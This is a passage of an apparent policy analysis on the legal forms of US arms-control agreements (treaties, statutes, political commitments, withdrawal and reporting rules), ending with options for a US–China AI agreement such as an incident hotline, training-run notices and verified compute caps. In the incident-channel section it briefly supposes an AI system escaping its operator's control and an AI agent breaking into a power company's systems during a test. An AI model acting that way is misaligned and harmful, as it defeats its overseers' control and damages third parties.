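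Officials already disagreed about the statute in 1972. In the White House's *Press Conference of Senator Hugh Scott and Congressman Gerald R. Ford* (1972), Nixon's press secretary, Ron Ziegler, said the law, including the act that had created the arms control agency, did not require Congress to approve the Interim Agreement. Ford, then the House Republican leader, was less sure, saying "it can be argued". Nixon asked for approval anyway, so nobody had to resolve the disagreement.

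A court might not resolve it today either. When members of Congress sued President Carter for ending a defense treaty with Taiwan, four Supreme Court justices thought courts should not decide the dispute because it was political. Congress would probably have to enforce section 2573(b) itself, for example by refusing to fund the agreement.

### Can Congress take the Senate's place?

Under Section 2573(b), a law is an acceptable alternative to a treaty. The Justice Department went further in its 1996 opinion, concluding that Congress could authorize the President to make substantial changes to an existing arms treaty without the two-thirds vote. The White House had requested the opinion because Congress was considering a bill to prohibit changes to the ABM Treaty unless the President made them by treaty.

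The argument has four steps.

1. A treaty is both a law inside the United States and a promise to another country.
2. Congress can override the domestic law with a later statute, as the Supreme Court held in 1884.
3. Congress cannot cancel the promise to the other country on its own, but the two countries can change it by agreement.
4. The President can make that agreement if Congress authorizes it, because the two branches' powers over foreign affairs and defense are together sufficient.

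The last step is the disputed one. The Justice Department supported it mainly with examples. Congress authorized agreements on foreign mail in 1792, and the United States annexed Texas and Hawaii without treaties. Congress approved the Interim Agreement in 1972 and American participation in monitoring and peacekeeping in the Sinai in 1975 and 1981. The department also cited the Biden Condition on the INF Treaty, in which the Senate accepted that either a new treaty or a statute could change a treaty's agreed interpretation.

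These examples show that the political branches have often used laws in place of treaties, but not that a law can replace a treaty on every subject. The Harvard law professor Laurence Tribe argued in 1995 that the Constitution makes the two-thirds process exclusive for agreements that count as treaties. Otherwise, he thought, the President and a simple majority could avoid a protection that the Constitution gives to a minority of senators. The opinion cites Tribe's article but does not address his argument in detail. It was also advice from executive branch lawyers, which the Senate did not have to accept.

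Senators had long resisted losing control over the form of agreements. In the mid-1970s, a Senate hearing on the treaty power included a list of executive agreements "Which Should Have Been Treaties". In 1997 the Senate made Clinton promise to submit the memorandum on the Soviet Union's successors under the ABM Treaty. In March 2002, Joseph Biden and Jesse Helms wrote to Secretary of State Colin Powell demanding that the agreement later known as the Moscow Treaty come to the Senate as a treaty. They had disagreed about the INF condition and the test ban, but they agreed about the Senate's powers. Bush submitted the agreement as a treaty.

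The senators' legal claim is weak if it means that every significant arms limit must be a treaty. The Senate helped pass the 1961 law, which allows Congress to authorize an arms agreement by statute, and then voted for such an agreement in 1972. The claim is much stronger against a President who wants to impose such a limit without any vote.

Politically, though, the Senate can often get its way even when its legal case is weak. A joint resolution also has to pass the Senate, and senators who resent its use in place of a treaty can vote against it. They can also hold up other business, as they did when they delayed the Chemical Weapons Convention to get a vote on the ABM agreements.

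### Why trade changed form and arms control did not

Trade agreements moved away from the treaty form because the House had to be involved anyway. The Constitution gives Congress power over tariffs and foreign commerce, and bills to raise revenue have to start in the House, so a treaty to cut tariffs would normally have needed a law as well. Congress began letting Presidents adjust tariffs in response to other countries' policies, and the Supreme Court upheld such laws in 1892 and 1928. From 1934, Congress authorized Presidents in advance to negotiate tariff cuts. By the 1990s, it was approving major trade agreements by law.

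Most arms treaties limit weapons the government owns, so they require few changes to laws on private conduct. The House therefore has less reason to claim a role in approving them, and replacing treaties with congressional-executive agreements would take an exclusive power from the Senate without solving an obvious problem. A two-thirds vote can also help the President, because it shows other governments that the agreement has support in both parties.

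A 1988 State Department memo, which the Justice Department quotes, found that neither the Constitution nor the 1961 law dictated which form to use. It also noted that Presidents had sent all but one of the significant arms agreements of the preceding decades to the Senate as treaties. The use of treaties for arms control is therefore more a matter of custom than of law. The custom would be easiest to change for an agreement that, like a trade agreement, regulates private business and needs the House to pass a law.

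### Why companies may not be bound

An agreement can bind the United States without giving the government power over American companies. Some treaty provisions are "self-executing", meaning courts can apply them without a new law. In 1801, the Supreme Court applied a new treaty with France directly to a captured French ship. Other provisions are promises that the government will act, and Congress may have to pass a law before the government can keep them. Lawyers generally agree that a treaty cannot by itself spend public money or create a crime.

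The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how long this can take. It requires governments to report on certain private chemical plants and open them to inspection. It entered into force for the United States on April 29, 1997, but Congress did not pass the main law to carry it out until October 21, 1998. For nearly eighteen months, the United States was bound by these requirements but lacked the full legal power to impose them on industry.

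A sole executive agreement gives a President even less authority. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize private steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress or the Constitution. An agreement with another government would not necessarily supply that authority. An existing law, such as one on exports, may give the President enough power, and the President can also write conditions into government contracts. Any other rules for private companies would need legislation from Congress.

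An agreement that regulates companies could, if it were a treaty, need the votes of 67 senators and then a law passed by both houses, with 60 senators to end debate. If it were a congressional-executive agreement instead, a single law could both approve it and set its domestic rules. The treaty route would probably also be slower, since Kelley and Pevehouse found that a treaty waits longer for consent if it needs a new law.

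## Political commitments: quick to make, easy to leave

A President who can't get 67 senators to approve a treaty or Congress to pass a law can still make a political commitment, a nonbinding promise that needs no vote. The United States and the Soviet Union used such promises to take thousands of nuclear weapons out of service in the early 1990s. The next President can drop a political commitment without breaking international law. But Presidents have also withdrawn from treaties that the Senate approved, so treaties may last less reliably than they seem to.

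### How a President makes one

Whether an agreement is binding depends mostly on its wording. The State Department advises negotiators of nonbinding agreements to avoid words such as "shall" and "agree", and to write "should" or "intend to" instead. A binding executive agreement needs the department's permission before talks begin and again before signing, but a nonbinding one does not. A Federal Trade Commission official told Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023, *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*) that the agency usually checks an agreement by emailing the department's treaty office, which approves the text or suggests changing "shall" to "intend to".

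Two governments can disagree about whether their agreement is binding, because there is no universally accepted test. The United States considered its 2015 nuclear deal with Iran nonbinding, while Iran insisted that it was binding.

The Constitution does not mention nonbinding agreements, and neither the Supreme Court nor the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel has ruled on the President's power to make them. Bradley and colleagues think the power comes from the President's control of diplomacy. A President can announce what the United States intends to do, and in a nonbinding agreement two governments announce their intentions together. The State Department takes a similar view. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department cited only Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the President's powers, for every nonbinding instrument in its published reports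 to Congress through October 2025.

A political commitment creates no legal duty, so the Senate has no treaty to approve. It also does not become American law, and the President can carry it out only with powers the office already has. Obama, for example, could lift sanctions on Iran because Congress had let Presidents waive them.

Other governments sometimes refuse a promise so easy to break. George W. Bush first offered Vladimir Putin a nonbinding agreement on the cuts later written into the Moscow Treaty. Putin insisted on a legally binding one, partly to make sure the United States was firmly committed.

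### How common they have become

Both treaties and binding executive agreements have become rarer. Clinton sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year, George W. Bush about 12 and Obama about five. Trump sent five in total during the first three and a half years of his first term. Executive agreements fell from 257 a year under Clinton to 148 under Obama.

Nobody in the government kept a full list of nonbinding agreements, so Bradley and colleagues built two databases. One has more than 800 joint statements and communiqués from the White House and the State Department. The other has more than 2,400 formal nonbinding agreements, which resemble contracts, with numbered articles and often a clause on how to leave. To find these, the researchers searched agency websites, filed 23 freedom-of-information requests and sued three departments. They then recorded each agreement's date, subject and wording,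 and interviewed officials.

The number of formal agreements rose gradually from 1989 and faster from the late 2000s. By 2016, the last year of the comparison, the two databases together were starting to show more nonbinding agreements than binding ones.

The data are incomplete. Agencies have lost track of many older agreements, which makes the growth look steeper than it was. The Defense Department found more than 6,000 documents that might qualify but had released only several hundred, so the totals are far too low. Nearly all the officials interviewed said their agencies were using nonbinding agreements more, which suggests the growth is real, though its rate is unknown.

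More than half of these agreements concern cooperation between regulators, such as the American and Canadian agencies that police alcohol and tobacco smuggling. Only 9 percent are mainly about nonproliferation. For arms limits, a few large cases are therefore better evidence than the totals.

### Four promises about weapons

| Commitment | Start | Content | Checking | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
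| SALT II's limits | Jan. 1980, six months after signing | Caps on long-range missiles and bombers | Satellites and other remote monitoring | Nearly 7 years |
| Bush–Gorbachev withdrawals | 1991, eight days between the two announcements | Short-range nuclear weapons | None agreed | 35 years so far, partly kept |
| Iran nuclear deal | Jan. 2016, 186 days after agreement | Limits on Iran's nuclear program in return for lifting sanctions | International inspectors | 2.3 years until the US exit |
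| New START's limits after expiry | No agreement | Long-range warheads and launchers | No inspections | – |

In January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate on SALT II, but the United States and the Soviet Union said they would act in keeping with the treaty. As a candidate, Reagan had called it "fatally flawed", but in 1982 he promised not to undercut it as long as the Soviets showed equal restraint. In 1985 he retired an old missile submarine so that a new one would not put the United States over a treaty limit.

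The promise preserved the treaty's caps but not the reductions it required. The Soviet Union had about 2,500 long-range launchers in 1979 and never removed the roughly 250 it would have had to give up if the treaty had entered into force. Reagan also accused Moscow of building a forbidden new missile and of encoding its test data to hide it from American monitors.

In May 1986 Reagan announced that SALT II would no longer guide American decisions. That November the Air Force put into service one more bomber with cruise missiles than the treaty allowed. The United States had still kept its promise to observe the treaty past the end of 1985, when the treaty would have expired.

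After a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, American officials worried about who would control Soviet nuclear weapons if the country broke up. On September 27 Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. Bush asked Moscow to do the same, and Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, on October 5. By comparison, the two governments had just spent nine years negotiating START I.

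Bush reported in July 1992 that the American withdrawals were complete. A treaty could hardly have worked so fast, since the Soviet Union dissolved less than three months after Gorbachev's announcement.

The two leaders could move quickly because neither asked for inspections or an exchange of data. Russia later said it had cut its short-range weapons by three-quarters, but the United States could not confirm the figure, and American officials say Russia has not kept all its promises. The withdrawals were still worth making without inspections, because each side thought it was safer with fewer of its own weapons scattered among military units. A government more worried about the other side cheating than about accidents with its own weapons would have wanted more proof.

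In the nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran agreed to limit its enrichment of uranium, the process that makes fuel for reactors or, at higher levels, for bombs. In return, the United States and other countries would lift sanctions. Secretary of State John Kerry told a House committee that the deal was not a treaty because "you can't pass a treaty anymore." He was exaggerating, since the Senate had approved New START less than five years earlier, but this deal could not have passed as a treaty.

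In May 2015, before the talks had ended, Congress passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act. It gave Congress up to 60 days to study any deal and barred Obama from lifting statutory sanctions during that time. The deal could go ahead unless both houses passed a resolution of disapproval. Obama could veto the resolution, and opponents would then need two-thirds of each house to override him. This meant that 34 senators could save the deal, whereas a treaty needs the support of 67.

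On September 10 the Senate voted 58 to 42 to end debate on the resolution, two votes short of the 60 required. The deal survived, although Bradley and colleagues note that majorities in both houses opposed it. As a treaty, it would have fallen about 25 votes short of the two-thirds majority needed for approval.

Avoiding the Senate did not make the Iran deal especially quick. Iran first had to remove thousands of centrifuges and ship out most of its enriched uranium, so the main limits and the lifting of sanctions took effect only on January 16, 2016. The INF Treaty, which needed the Senate's consent, took ten days less to go from signing to entry into force.

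The deal also showed that a nonbinding agreement can have strict checks. International inspectors monitored Iran's nuclear sites and repeatedly found that Iran was within the limits. On May 8, 2018, Trump left the deal anyway and began restoring sanctions. Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year before exceeding them. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in a letter that the next President could revoke an executive agreement "with the stroke of a pen".

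New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Even before it expired, it had come to resemble a political commitment. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, including inspections, but said it would keep to the limits.

In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to New START's caps for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did too. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, without an extension, the German broadcaster DW reported. Hours later, Trump called for a new treaty instead of an extension of the caps (Sasipornkarn, 2026, *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*).

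Over the next two weeks it was hard to tell whether the two governments had agreed on anything:

- The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* had declared that neither side was bound any longer and that both could choose their next steps, although Russia would act "responsibly".
- On February 7, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.
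- On February 11, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said his country would keep to the limits as long as the United States did, according to Al Jazeera's *Russia says it will stick to limits of expired nuclear treaty* (2026).
- On February 17, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw denied that there was a "gentlemen's agreement" to observe the limits. "I know of no such agreement," Yeaw said, in RFE/RL's *New START*.

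In July a Russian envoy, Gennady Gatilov, said the United States had not officially announced an increase in warheads. He added that it had confirmed it was ready to put more on its missiles and to convert some aircraft back to carrying nuclear weapons, according to the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026). A source told Kommersant in August that the two sides were not talking. In late September the Kremlin complained that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026).

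Russia's allies were still expressing regret in November that the offer had come to nothing, according to *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that month and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to another Sputnik article, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), but that need is much easier to agree on than a number of warheads.

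Both countries may still be within New START's limits, but without inspections neither can be sure how many warheads the other has deployed. Satellite images can show silos and submarines, but not the warheads inside a missile. Lavrov's promise also depended on the United States showing restraint, which Washington had not promised to do. In 1976, by contrast, each government publicly said it would keep to the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests.

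### Do treaties last longer?

The table compares three political commitments with three treaties that the United States left. The Treaty on Open Skies let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The last column shows how many times the White House had changed parties.

| Agreement | Form | In effect | US exit | Years | Party changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM | Treaty | Oct. 1972 | June 2002 | 29.7 | 4 |
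| INF | Treaty | June 1988 | Aug. 2019 | 31.2 | 4 |
| Open Skies | Treaty | Jan. 2002 | Nov. 2020 | 18.9 | 2 |
| SALT II's limits | Political commitment | Jan. 1980 | Nov. 1986 | 6.9 | 1 |
| Iran deal | Political commitment | Jan. 2016 | May 2018 | 2.3 | 1 |
| 1991 withdrawals | Political commitment | Oct. 1991 | None | 35 so far | 6 |

The treaties lasted much longer than SALT II's limits or the Iran deal, and the table leaves out treaties that are still in force, such as the Limited Test Ban. But the reason may be broad political support rather than the Senate's consent, since presidents tend to send the Senate agreements that already have that support. The ABM and INF treaties passed the Senate almost unanimously, while 58 senators tried to block the Iran deal. The 1991 withdrawals faced little opposition and outlasted both treaties without a Senate vote. The American moratorium on nuclear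 tests has also lasted since 1992 without a treaty in force.

Self-interest also affects whether a political commitment lasts. The 1991 withdrawals removed weapons that the American military no longer wanted, so later Presidents had little to gain by reversing them. The Iran deal required the United States to keep waiving sanctions that the deal's opponents wanted to restore. SALT II was in between, because its caps became a burden only when the United States had new weapons to deploy.

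A treaty gives the other side more warning. The three treaties in the table required six months' notice of withdrawal, while Trump could leave the Iran deal in a day. The difference was smaller in practice. When the United States gave notice on the INF Treaty in February 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, it also suspended its obligations. When it left the Iran deal, it gave companies up to 180 days to end their business with Iran before the sanctions returned.

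US negotiators think a binding promise is "stickier", as Bradley and colleagues put it. Breaking a binding promise does more harm to a country's reputation. But the broad support shown by a Senate vote probably matters more, because it protects an agreement when a new president takes office.

Even if a treaty lasts longer, it may never enter into force. Suppose a treaty would last *T* years, a political commitment would last *C* years, and the treaty's chance of entering into force is *p*. Ignoring the wait, the treaty provides more years of limits on average only if

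$$p > \frac{C}{T}$$

If a treaty would last 20 years and a political commitment five, the treaty is the better choice when its chance of Senate approval is above 25 percent. Most of the nine treaties with Moscow would have met that threshold, but an Iran treaty would have had almost no chance, so Obama's realistic choice was between a short-lived deal and no deal.

### Who can leave a treaty?

The Constitution explains how to make treaties but not how to end them. In 1798 Congress ended four treaties with France by passing a law. During the 19th century, Congress or the Senate usually authorized the President to leave a treaty, or approved the decision afterwards. In 1899 President McKinley, acting alone, ended parts of a trade treaty with Switzerland, and over the next century it became normal for presidents to end treaties this way.

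The courts have not decided whether a president can constitutionally withdraw from a treaty without Congress's approval. In the 1979 Taiwan treaty case, four justices voted to dismiss the suit because they considered the question political. Justice Lewis Powell also voted to dismiss it, but only because Congress had not formally opposed the withdrawal. He thought the Court would have to decide the question if Congress formally opposed a withdrawal.

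Congress has since given the courts more to decide by legislating on treaty withdrawal. In 2019 it required 120 days' notice to Congress before the United States could begin leaving the Open Skies Treaty. Trump started the withdrawal in 2020 without giving that notice. The Justice Department argued that the requirement was unconstitutional because the President alone has the power to leave treaties. According to the Congressional Research Service, the executive branch had apparently never publicly claimed that exclusive power before.

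In 2023 Congress passed a law that bars the President from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. It appears to be the first ban of its kind. If a President ignored it, someone would have to persuade a court to hear the case. Judges usually require a plaintiff to show a specific personal injury, and they have often turned away members of Congress who sued over foreign policy. But in 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that courts could decide whether a law about passports intruded on the President's foreign affairs powers, so a judge might find it harder to dismiss a NATO case as a political question rather than a legal one.

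Taheran (2023) writes in *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* that Trump's first administration ended five Senate-approved treaties as if they were nonbinding. Taheran argues that Congress can restrict withdrawal and that the Supreme Court should enforce the restriction. That could make the Senate's consent a stronger safeguard in the future. For now, if an arms treaty allows withdrawal, the Senate's consent gives it little legal protection from a President who wants to leave.

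### What the President has to report

The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 originally required the Secretary of State to send Congress every executive agreement within 60 days of its entry into force. It did not cover nonbinding agreements. Congress amended the act in December 2022, and the changes took effect in September 2023.

The Secretary now reports every month to the leaders of both houses and to their foreign affairs committees. The reports must include the text of new executive agreements and "qualifying" nonbinding instruments, with the legal authority for each. A nonbinding instrument qualifies in one of two ways:

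- It "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on American foreign policy. The State Department considers, for example, whether it creates a new commitment or risk for the whole country, requires a change in US law or is of public interest.
- The chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee asks for it in writing. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used this power to request the arrangements for detaining people in El Salvador whom the United States had deported. The Secretary included them in the next month's report.

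The department has a lot of discretion over what counts as significant. Its yearly digest of international law, which also covers only "significant" developments, included 112 formal nonbinding agreements from 1989 to 2019. Bradley and colleagues found more than 2,300 from the same years. A written request can fill some of the gap, but only if a member of Congress knows there is something to ask for.

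The act also exempts any nonbinding instrument that officials sign or carry out under authorities that the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies rely on. This seems to apply even if a committee leader asks for the text. The exemption could matter a great deal for arms control. If a President promised to keep nuclear missiles off ships, for example, the Navy would carry out the promise, so the administration could argue that it did not have to report the promise.

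Spoken promises are another weak point. The act requires officials to write down binding oral agreements but not nonbinding ones. The Congressional Research Service thinks a court might take the omission as deliberate and suggests that Congress clarify the law. It is unclear whether the administration would have had to report a nonbinding oral deal on New START's limits.

### What Congress can do about it

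Congress receives a report on a political commitment, but the commitment takes effect without its approval and remains in effect even if the report is late. To stop one, Congress has to pass a law and, as it would have had to with the Iran deal, override a veto in both houses.

Congress is in a stronger position if the President needs something from it. It can refuse to fund a promised program, take back the power to waive sanctions, or put its conditions into a spending bill that the President cannot risk vetoing. It can also demand a review before the President acts, as it did with Iran.

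Congress has used its control of spending both to defend political commitments and to undo them. In August 1986, after Reagan announced that he would no longer follow SALT II, the House voted to deny money for weapons that exceeded some of the treaty's limits. It dropped the ban in October as Reagan prepared to meet Gorbachev in Iceland. Biden tried to cancel a submarine-launched nuclear cruise missile, a type of weapon that George H. W. Bush had withdrawn in 1991. Congress kept funding the missile and in 2023 ordered the Pentagon to develop it.

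## Which parts of a US–China AI agreement could take effect without the Senate

The United States and China have already made several political commitments about AI without a Senate vote. They have promised to hold talks, to warn each other about incidents and to keep people in charge of some military decisions. None of these promises limits how either country builds AI, and each government has announced them in its own words.

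### What the two governments have agreed since 2024

| Date | Promise | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Nov. 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Each government's summary of a Biden–Xi meeting |
| May 2026 | The two governments will hold talks on AI | A Chinese Foreign Ministry briefing |
| Sept. 2026 | A continuing AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Separate American and Chinese lists of summit results |
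| Nov. 2026 | Humans are involved in military decisions that use AI | A television interview with the US Treasury Secretary |

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the nuclear promise in Lima on November 16, 2024. It covers the decision to launch, but not the warning systems and analysis a leader would rely on to make it. US and Chinese officials had held their first government talks on AI in Geneva that May. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated AI as a security problem. China seemed to see the talks more as a way to stabilize its overall relationship with the United States.

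During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the US and Chinese leaders agreed that their governments would talk about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations. Trade officials had taken over the subject from the diplomats and security staff who handled it in 2024.

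Xi then made a state visit to Washington. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh and covers it in three short sentences. The two sides agree to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses almost the same wording but calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

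Neither text defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear what would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) says the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some analysts thought the working groups could keep problems from escalating.

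The November promise is the least clear. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the result on CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the promise from that interview: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that neither country should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

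Requiring a human in every decision could rule out the defenses on some warships that can fire at incoming missiles automatically because a person would be too slow. It would also go further than the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, whose standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A promise limited to major operations would probably change nothing, since no government is known to let software start a war.

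China's account supports neither version. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

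As of December 5, 2026, Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne expects the meeting to cover tariff cuts and the future of a tariff truce.

### How China would approve an agreement

China has a ratification step much like the American one. Under its constitution and a 1990 law on concluding treaties, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify a treaty, and the President then carries out its decision. The Standing Committee has about 170 members, usually meets every two months, and decides by a simple majority of all its members.

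The Standing Committee has to decide on these kinds of agreement:

- treaties of peace, friendship and cooperation, and other political treaties
- agreements on territory and borders
- agreements on extradition and legal assistance
- agreements that conflict with existing Chinese law
- any agreement that the parties have made subject to ratification
- other agreements that require ratification.

Chinese law does not list arms control separately among the agreements that the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress must ratify. But the list includes any treaty that the parties agree to make subject to ratification, as they normally would for an arms treaty. The State Council, China's cabinet, can approve some lesser agreements itself, and a ministry can conclude others in its own name and file them with the State Council. Negotiators write the ratification clause, so they can largely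 decide whether the Standing Committee has a role.

The Standing Committee's approval can take months or years. China and Russia signed a friendship treaty on July 16, 2001, and the committee approved it 103 days later. China and the United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention on January 13, 1993, but the committee did not approve it until December 30, 1996. China deposited its ratification almost four months later, on April 25, 1997, the same day as the United States.

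The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty has been pending even longer. The Chinese government sent it to the legislature in early 2000, and China has still not ratified it. Members of the legislature's Standing Committee do not defy the Communist Party's leaders on matters like this, so the delay must suit the leadership.

Both cases suggest that China watches what the United States does before committing itself. If so, a delay in the Senate could also delay China's ratification of an AI treaty, because China might wait until American approval looked certain.

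### Three possible agreements

The table compares three hypothetical agreements. The times run from the day the governments settle the terms until they are carrying them out.

| | Hotline and statement of principle | Testing standards and notice of training runs | Verified limits on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it limit "armaments"? | Almost certainly not | Probably not | Arguable |
| Does a law have to bind private labs? | No | Only if notice is compulsory | Yes |
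| Do inspectors need access? | No | No | Yes |
| Best legal form | Political commitment | Political commitment, or an executive agreement | Congressional-executive agreement, or a treaty plus a law |
| Votes in Congress | None | None if voluntary; otherwise a majority of the House and 60 senators | The same, plus 67 senators if it is a treaty |
| Chinese approval | The ministries concerned | Ministries, perhaps the State Council | Standing Committee |
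| Closest past case | 1963 hotline | 1988 missile launch notices | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Likely time | 2 to 12 months | 6 to 18 months if voluntary, 1 to 3 years if not | 2 to 7 years, if ever |

### A hotline and a statement of principle

A hotline limits no weapons, so the 1961 law that requires a treaty or an act of Congress for significant arms limits does not apply. Whether the law covers the statement of principle is slightly less clear, because a binding ban on weapons that choose their own targets might count as a limit on armaments. A nonbinding statement falls outside the law because it does not "obligate" the United States to do anything.

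The time range comes from two earlier channels. Washington and Moscow signed the hotline agreement on June 20, 1963, and the line was working 71 days later. In September 1987 they agreed to open centers for exchanging notices about missiles and other military matters, and the centers opened 199 days later. Both signed agreements specified what the governments would build. The AI channel might take longer because the two sides may still have to agree on its purpose.

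They need at least four definitions before they can use it:

1. *What counts as an incident.* It could be an AI system that escapes its operator's control, a cyberattack by an AI agent, or the theft of a model.
2. *Who has to report.* A private company will often know about an incident before its government does.
3. *How soon.* A warning that arrives after the other side has already seen the damage may look like an excuse.
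4. *Who answers.* The call has to reach someone who can tell the military to wait.

The strongest reason to have a channel is that a malfunctioning AI system could look like a deliberate attack. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's systems during a test, Washington would want to tell Beijing it was an accident before Beijing decided how to respond. But the warning would help only if Beijing believed it, and a government that had launched a real attack would also have good reason to call it an accident.

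China might also not answer a hotline call. The American and Chinese defense ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, but in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary. China has tended to treat such contacts as a sign of good relations and to suspend them when relations are bad, which is when a hotline is most useful. Submitting a hotline agreement to the Senate as a treaty would not solve this problem.

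### Testing standards and notice of large training runs

The two governments could also agree on how to test advanced models for dangerous abilities and tell each other before a company starts an unusually large training run. Neither step would reduce or limit anything, so the 1961 law probably would not apply to them either.

They may already be moving toward the testing half. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods is a much smaller step than agreeing on a common standard. Some methods are also safer to share than others. A method for checking whether a model obeys its operators reveals little, but the other side might learn something about making biological weapons from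 a detailed test of whether a model can help with them.

The notices have a good precedent. On May 31, 1988, a day before the INF Treaty entered into force, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile tests. This was an executive agreement, and it took effect on signature. China has had a similar agreement with Russia since 2009. Such notices make it less likely that one side will mistake a test for an attack, without limiting how many missiles either side can launch.

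Governments launch missiles, but companies train the largest American models, and the US government cannot announce a training run it does not know about. In October 2023 Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make companies report training runs that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A later President could try the same thing, but companies might challenge it in court, and Biden's order only required them to report to the US government.

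The Trade Secrets Act could also prevent the President from passing the information to China. Under the Act, federal officials commit a crime if they disclose confidential business information without legal authorization, and a company's plans for its next model would often count as confidential. The President would therefore need either the companies' permission or a new law.

Getting the companies' permission is the faster way. Several leading labs already let a federal testing center examine models before release, and a few companies train nearly all of the largest models. The notice could also be very short, for example the month a training run will start and its approximate size. But a company could withdraw at any time, and the one with the most to hide would be the most likely to do so.

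A voluntary arrangement would probably take longer than the missile centers did, perhaps six to 18 months, because companies as well as governments would have to agree. If Congress had to make notice compulsory, passing the law might take three to 18 months, judging by the SALT I Interim Agreement and the law that carried out the Chemical Weapons Convention. Agencies would then have to write the rules, which took another 14 months for chemical plants.

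China might find it easier than the United States to get information from its AI developers. Its rules on public AI services already require many developers to register their algorithms and submit to security assessments, so the government can demand information without a new law. The US government would then depend on what the Chinese government chose to share. A Chinese lab's training run is also harder to detect from outside than a missile launch, which satellites and radar can pick up.

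### Verified limits on training

A cap on the size of training runs would be a much bigger step. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that considers superhuman AI a threat to human survival. They propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>, and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make the cap harder to enforce.

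Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 20 times as much compute as the cap would allow. The agreement would therefore stop all the leading labs from training new models the way they do now, although people could keep using existing ones.

To verify a cap, each side has to know where the other's chips are and what they are doing. The number of calculations in a training run is

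$$C = n \times r \times u \times t$$

Here *n* is the number of chips, *r* is the most calculations each can do per second, *u* is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice, and *t* is the time in seconds. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip from 2022, can do about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second. The times below assume it reaches 40 percent of that speed.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10<sup>22</sup> (monitoring) | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> (ban) |
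|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

The draft requires governments to register and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The threshold is so low because, as the table shows, a secret cluster of 1,000 chips could break the ban in a month. A cluster at the threshold would need five years.

The cap in the bottom row raises a different problem, because a large data center could exceed it overnight and spend the rest of the year on legal work. The INF Treaty's occasional short-notice visits were adequate because missiles take a long time to build and are hard to hide, but such visits would be almost useless for a data center. Inspectors would need equipment that monitored the chips continuously, inside buildings that also hold companies' secrets and their customers' data.

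#### Which legal form fits?

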